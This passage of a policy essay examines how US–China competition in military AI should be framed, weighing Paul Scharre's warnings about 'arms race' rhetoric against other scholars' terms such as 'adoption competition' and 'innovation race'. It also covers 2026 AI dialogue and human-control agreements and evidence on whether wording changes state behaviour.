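In 2025 Scharre was more concerned about China. He told 80,000 Hours that the American military had fairly robust procedures for testing new weapons, whereas the Chinese military might take more risks because it felt behind. If Xi Jinping wanted a drone in service, officers might deploy it even with a high failure rate. The commission on AI had likewise predicted in 2021 that China and Russia would test less rigorously than the United States. But Scharre gave no example of the Chinese military skipping tests, and the current and former Chinese officers he had spoken to were sceptical of AI and wanted people to supervise it. Hegseth's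 instruction, issued a few months after Scharre spoke, also makes the contrast with American practice less clear.

There seems to be no public case in which investigators have traced a military AI accident or a skipped test to rivalry between the United States and China. Hegseth's instruction shows a willingness to accept more risk, but it is not a documented case of a shortcut. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because militaries keep most of their test records secret. The V-22's missing tests, for example, became widely known only after people had died.

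### The talks between the United States and China

The official talks that Scharre had hoped for made some progress in the autumn of 2026. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two sides' nearly identical sentences about this. The main difference was that the White House wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That may matter as much for Scharre's purposes, because a drone's strange move is less dangerous if commanders can ask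 each other about it.

The incident channel does not require much trust. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), described the two countries as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up and Beijing fears falling further behind. But they argued that both have an interest in containing AI-enabled cyber incidents before these spread through shared software and supply chains. A warning would serve that interest without slowing either side down. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, by mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

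According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Scharre had recommended similar openness about TEVV, although Bessent was talking about AI models in general, not weapons. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

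Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At one point he said the agreement was that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

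Taken literally, Bessent's broad version could rule out the automatic missile defences that warships have carried for decades. His narrow version would barely affect the arms race in speed, because a president could personally order an operation in which thousands of drones then fought too fast for anyone to follow. Scharre mostly fears what would happen after that order.

President Biden and Xi set a precedent by agreeing that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scharre called the agreement really significant, but he wanted the two governments to spell out what it meant in practice and how each could assure the other that it was complying. He had no full answer himself. Other countries can count missile silos, but human control depends on software and procedures, and a state that opened these to inspection would expose its weaknesses. He told 80,000 Hours that verification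 matters less when a state would keep the promise anyway. He thought this was true of nuclear launches, because automating them would be unwise whatever anyone else did. It is much less true of drone battles, because a commander who suspects the other side of cheating has a strong reason to take people out of the decision as well.

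## How should US–China competition in AI be described, and do other scholars agree?

Scharre thinks talk of an arms race is harmful as well as inaccurate. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, he asks states to avoid messages, such as claims of an "AI arms race", that could tempt others to cut corners on testing or human control. If American officials announce that they are racing to field AI, Chinese officers may conclude they have no time for long tests.

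Scharre wants officials to admit the risks openly. American policymakers, he writes, had often kept quiet about the dangers of military competition in AI, and he understood why. People trying to get a slow bureaucracy to adopt a new technology do not want to call it immature, and some may have feared that engineers would refuse to work with the military. But he argues that a country can acknowledge risks and still compete, as the United States does in space and with nuclear weapons. His model was the report of the National Security Commission on AI, which made sweeping proposals for faster military adoption but also included a chapter on autonomous weapons and the risks of AI in war.

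This advice does not depend on Wallace's definition. Even if the phrase became accurate, announcing a race could still encourage shortcuts.

Scharre was writing for states and defence officials, whose words a rival may read as a sign of what their forces will do next. Scholars and journalists don't send such signals, so any advice for them has to be inferred from his. The most natural inference is that they should say exactly what the US and China are competing over, since officials may borrow their phrases.

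### "Adoption competition"

In 2025 Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the United States and China are in an "adoption competition", a contest over which military first puts widely available AI to good use. He supposed that the leading American laboratories were six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones. But he estimated that the American military is at least five years behind the American laboratories, so a lead of a year "means nothing". On these figures, if the Chinese military adopted AI two years sooner than the American military, it would more than cancel the American laboratories' lead.

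He also argued from history that armies gain more from working out how to use a tank or an aeroplane than from getting one first. He thought it was unclear whether the United States or China was better at this. In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he went further, writing that drones and AI would not give the United States the kind of technological lead it once had in stealth and precision-guided weapons. He pointed to the war with Iran, in which American forces made more than 13,000 strikes but Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones.

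Others have reached a similar view. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes China's military AI as "better understood as an adoption contest" than as a technology contest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* keeps the word "race" but also says that adoption decides which military wins.

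The argument holds only while militaries are slow to adopt AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) blamed the American delay on military culture, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base, and did not expect much to change quickly in peacetime. But it thought a total war with a country like China would remove most of these barriers. A laboratory's lead that has little value in peacetime could then become valuable within months.

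"Adoption competition" is a more accurate term than "arms race", but it isn't obviously safer. A military can win an adoption competition by fielding AI sooner, and trying to do so could lead it to skip tests. Scharre (2026) wrote in March that the Pentagon's AI strategy "rightly focuses on speed". He added that the processes for checking AI would need to catch up. He also said the real obstacles to adoption were bureaucracy, slow purchasing and resistance to change, not ethics policies. An official who used his term without these qualifications could easily send the message he warned against in 2021.

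### Scharre's own use of "race"

Scharre has used the word "race" himself. His 2019 article in Foreign Affairs was subtitled "The Real Dangers of an AI Arms Race", and in 2023 the magazine published his "America Can Win the AI Race". Editors often choose such titles, but Scharre also writes of a race to lead in AI in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). TIME described the book as explaining how the United States can prevail over China. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, he compared competition in AI with the Space Race because both involved intense rivalry over a technology with military and civilian uses.

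None of this contradicts his 2021 argument, which left room for a technology race. It fits less well with his advice about messages, because a Chinese officer who reads that America can win the AI race is unlikely to consider which kind of race Scharre means. Still, Scharre no longer speaks for the Pentagon, and his books are not statements of American policy.

*Four Battlegrounds* also offers more exact terms for describing the competition. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he began the book by asking what countries are competing over in AI. His answer was data, computing power, talent and institutions. He left out algorithms because they are hard to keep secret and spread quickly. A country can be ahead in one of the four areas and behind in another, which the phrase "AI race" doesn't convey.

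### Critics who want to drop "race"

Some scholars object to "race" in any form. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that race rhetoric could encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and they looked for ways to describe AI that would encourage cooperation. They also discussed what the research community should do, offering advice for analysts that Scharre leaves out. Ó hÉigeartaigh titled his 2025 paper on the subject *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, but he still thought it plausible that AI would at some point let a leading country hold its advantage indefinitely.

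Two American law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that a race needs a finish line and that AI has none, unlike the Space Race, which ended when someone landed on the Moon. They also argue that a leader in AI often helps its rivals catch up. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, it said little about how the model worked. But the release proved that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later.

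They admit that some leads last. A few companies and countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips, because these depend on factories and on manufacturing skill that is hard to copy. This matters for AI too, since the most advanced models need those chips.

The argument about finish lines is a reason to avoid "race" but not "arms race". Britain and Germany's arms race before 1914 had no finish line either, and Wallace's definition does not require one. Arbel and Tokson, who do not mention Scharre, reverse part of his argument. He prefers to call the competition a "security dilemma", while they say that the race metaphor "manufactures" the dilemma. Their claim is probably too strong, because on Jervis's account American and Chinese military AI would cause alarm whatever anyone called the competition. Careless words could still make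 that alarm worse.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, does cite Scharre's 2021 essay, but only to set its question aside. He does not debate whether the metaphor is apt. His subject is how companies and politicians use it to argue against regulation, and he tests three assumptions behind that argument:

- a country that deregulates will gain a lasting lead;
- regulation slows innovation down a great deal;
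- the extra speed makes the country safer.

He responds to the first argument by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If a lead can disappear that quickly, he argues, a country should not give up permanent safeguards for it. As an example of the argument in use, he cites a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop US states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China, but Congress did not enact the proposal.

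### Other kinds of race

A different group keeps the word "race" and changes what it refers to. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"), summarise a study of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. They propose "geopolitical innovation race", and they compare it with an arms race on four points:

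| | Arms race | Geopolitical innovation race |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | One side's gain is the other's loss | Both sides can gain by cooperating |
| Who competes | States acting as single units | Networks of states, companies and researchers |
| Motives | Security | Security, wealth and status |
| What AI is | A weapon | A key technology with many uses |

The strategy papers fit the right-hand column better, though not perfectly. The three governments mostly present AI as a key technology and only occasionally as a weapon. The European Union leans towards cooperation, while the United States measures success by its lead over others. PEASEC's English summary, *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, adds that governments rarely use opportunities to cooperate across borders.

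Like Scharre, these researchers advise against the term "arms race" because it oversimplifies and could lead to escalation. Their summary does not cite him. Their evidence comes from what governments publish, which may differ from what their armed forces do, and the official papers they quote date from 2017 to 2021. They also say that the word "race" helps turn innovation into a geopolitical matter, although their own preferred term includes it.

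*The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races*, a 2025 forum in the journal *Geopolitics*, replaces the single "AI arms race" with several overlapping competitions in which AI strengthens nuclear, cyber and air forces. This is close to Horowitz's "many AI arms races" and fits the military evidence quite well, because two countries could race to build drones without racing to automate anything else.

### Could one country gain a decisive lead?

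All these descriptions assume that no single lead will settle the matter. Some people in AI disagree. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call their view the "dominance doctrine" and set out its steps:

1. AI becomes able to do most AI research itself.
2. The leading country's AI then improves faster than anyone else's, so that even a small lead grows.
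3. That AI designs new weapons, and perhaps defences that can stop nuclear missiles.
4. The leader can disarm its rivals cheaply and keep them from catching up.

If this is right, "race" is a good description, because there is something to win and coming second could be disastrous.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, shares some of this reasoning but calls for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, written in September, Amodei (2026) said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He wanted companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up, but he thought that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. He warned that a Chinese lead would enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *We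 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written in November, Amodei (2026) repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and called for cooperation with China on safety alongside continued export controls.

Amodei's critics come from both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objected to slowing down at all. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argued that fears of China's AI rest on a misreading of its capabilities. The "missile gap" was a supposed Soviet lead in the late 1950s that turned out not to exist.

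Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a "lead in AI" means. One country could have the best model while the other has more robots or more AI in its factories. He argues that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for example if China could hack American weapons and the United States could neither detect the attacks nor recover from them. Drones, by contrast, require minerals, factories and trained units as well as AI. He adds that a very large American lead might make China think its chance to act was running out, and so provoke the war the lead was supposed to prevent.

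Scharre's point about adoption supports Bauschard's argument about drones. It is weaker against the dominance doctrine, because Scharre assumed in 2025 that the laboratories' lead would stay at about a year. If AI research speeds itself up, a one-year lead could equal what used to be many years of progress. Even then, a military would have to build the new weapons and learn to use them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites Scharre among the sceptics who argue that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. This delay protects a rival least in cyberspace, because new weapons there don't have to be manufactured.

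Rendall and colleagues think the prospect of a decisive lead could start an intense arms race, and that people could then lose control of the AI itself. But they find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and they think the United States could still provoke such a race. Scharre's warning about messages therefore matters more now than it did in 2021, because an announcement could help start a race that one side has not yet joined.

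### Does the wording change what people do?

Scharre's advice assumes, on thin evidence, that talk of a race makes states less careful. In 2021 he cited *Mainframes* (2020), a study by Andrew Imbrie and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, to show that such language was common in headlines. *Mainframes* examined more than 4,000 English-language articles over seven years. The number that described AI as a competition grew, but their share of all articles about AI fell. The study measured how often writers used the description, so it could not show how the description affected readers.

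In *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), a survey of 2,000 American adults, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested how messages about an AI arms race affect readers' views. Everyone in the experiment first read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read a short news article with one of three messages: that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, or that humanity should use AI for the common good. All participants then said how much they agreed with spending more on military AI and with cooperating with China.

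Of the messages, only the warning of catastrophic war made much difference. It lowered support for spending more on military AI. This result fits Scharre's advice to be open about the risks, but it does not test his advice to avoid the phrase "arms race", because even the people who read no article had seen that phrase.

Scharre's claim is about officials, who unlike the public can cancel weapons tests, and neither study involved them. The nearest evidence about officials is journalism. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that senior people in the White House grew worried after the release of ChatGPT that very powerful AI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate. The article attributes American strategy towards China partly to these ideas. But these are beliefs about the technology, and the officials may have held them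 whatever they called the competition. The article also does not show the effect that Scharre fears, in which one country's talk of a race leads another country's military to test less.

### Rewriting a sentence about the race

Regardless of these effects, precise wording also lets people check a claim. The example below uses a remark by Senator Ted Cruz. The analysis and the reworded version are not Scharre's.

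In May 2025 Cruz announced a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that "the way to beat China in the AI race" was to "outrace them in innovation", not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations".

Cruz speaks of China as the opponent, but the developers he wants to protect are companies, and their rivals are Chinese companies. The two countries' armed forces are in a separate contest. He names no goal beyond innovation, which could mean better models, more sales or more scientific discoveries, and he gives no measure of who is ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the contest into computing power, models and applications, and estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China. The lead in models is much smaller. The part of Cruz's sentence that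 matters most for the law is his assumption that European rules would make American companies lose their lead.

A more exact version might read:

> American companies have far more computing power than Chinese companies, and their best models are some months ahead. I want them to keep that lead. I believe rules like the European Union's would delay new American models by longer than the lead, so Congress should not adopt them.

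This is still an argument against regulation, and Cruz could probably accept it. But an opponent can now ask which European rules would cause a delay, how long it would last, and whether the rules would prevent enough harm to justify the delay. The original makes those questions look like a failure to take China seriously.

If Cruz meant military power, he would need to say which country's forces are putting reliable AI into service sooner. Scharre estimates that those forces are years behind AI companies, so a few months' delay to a new model would matter much less to them than the Pentagon's own bureaucracy.
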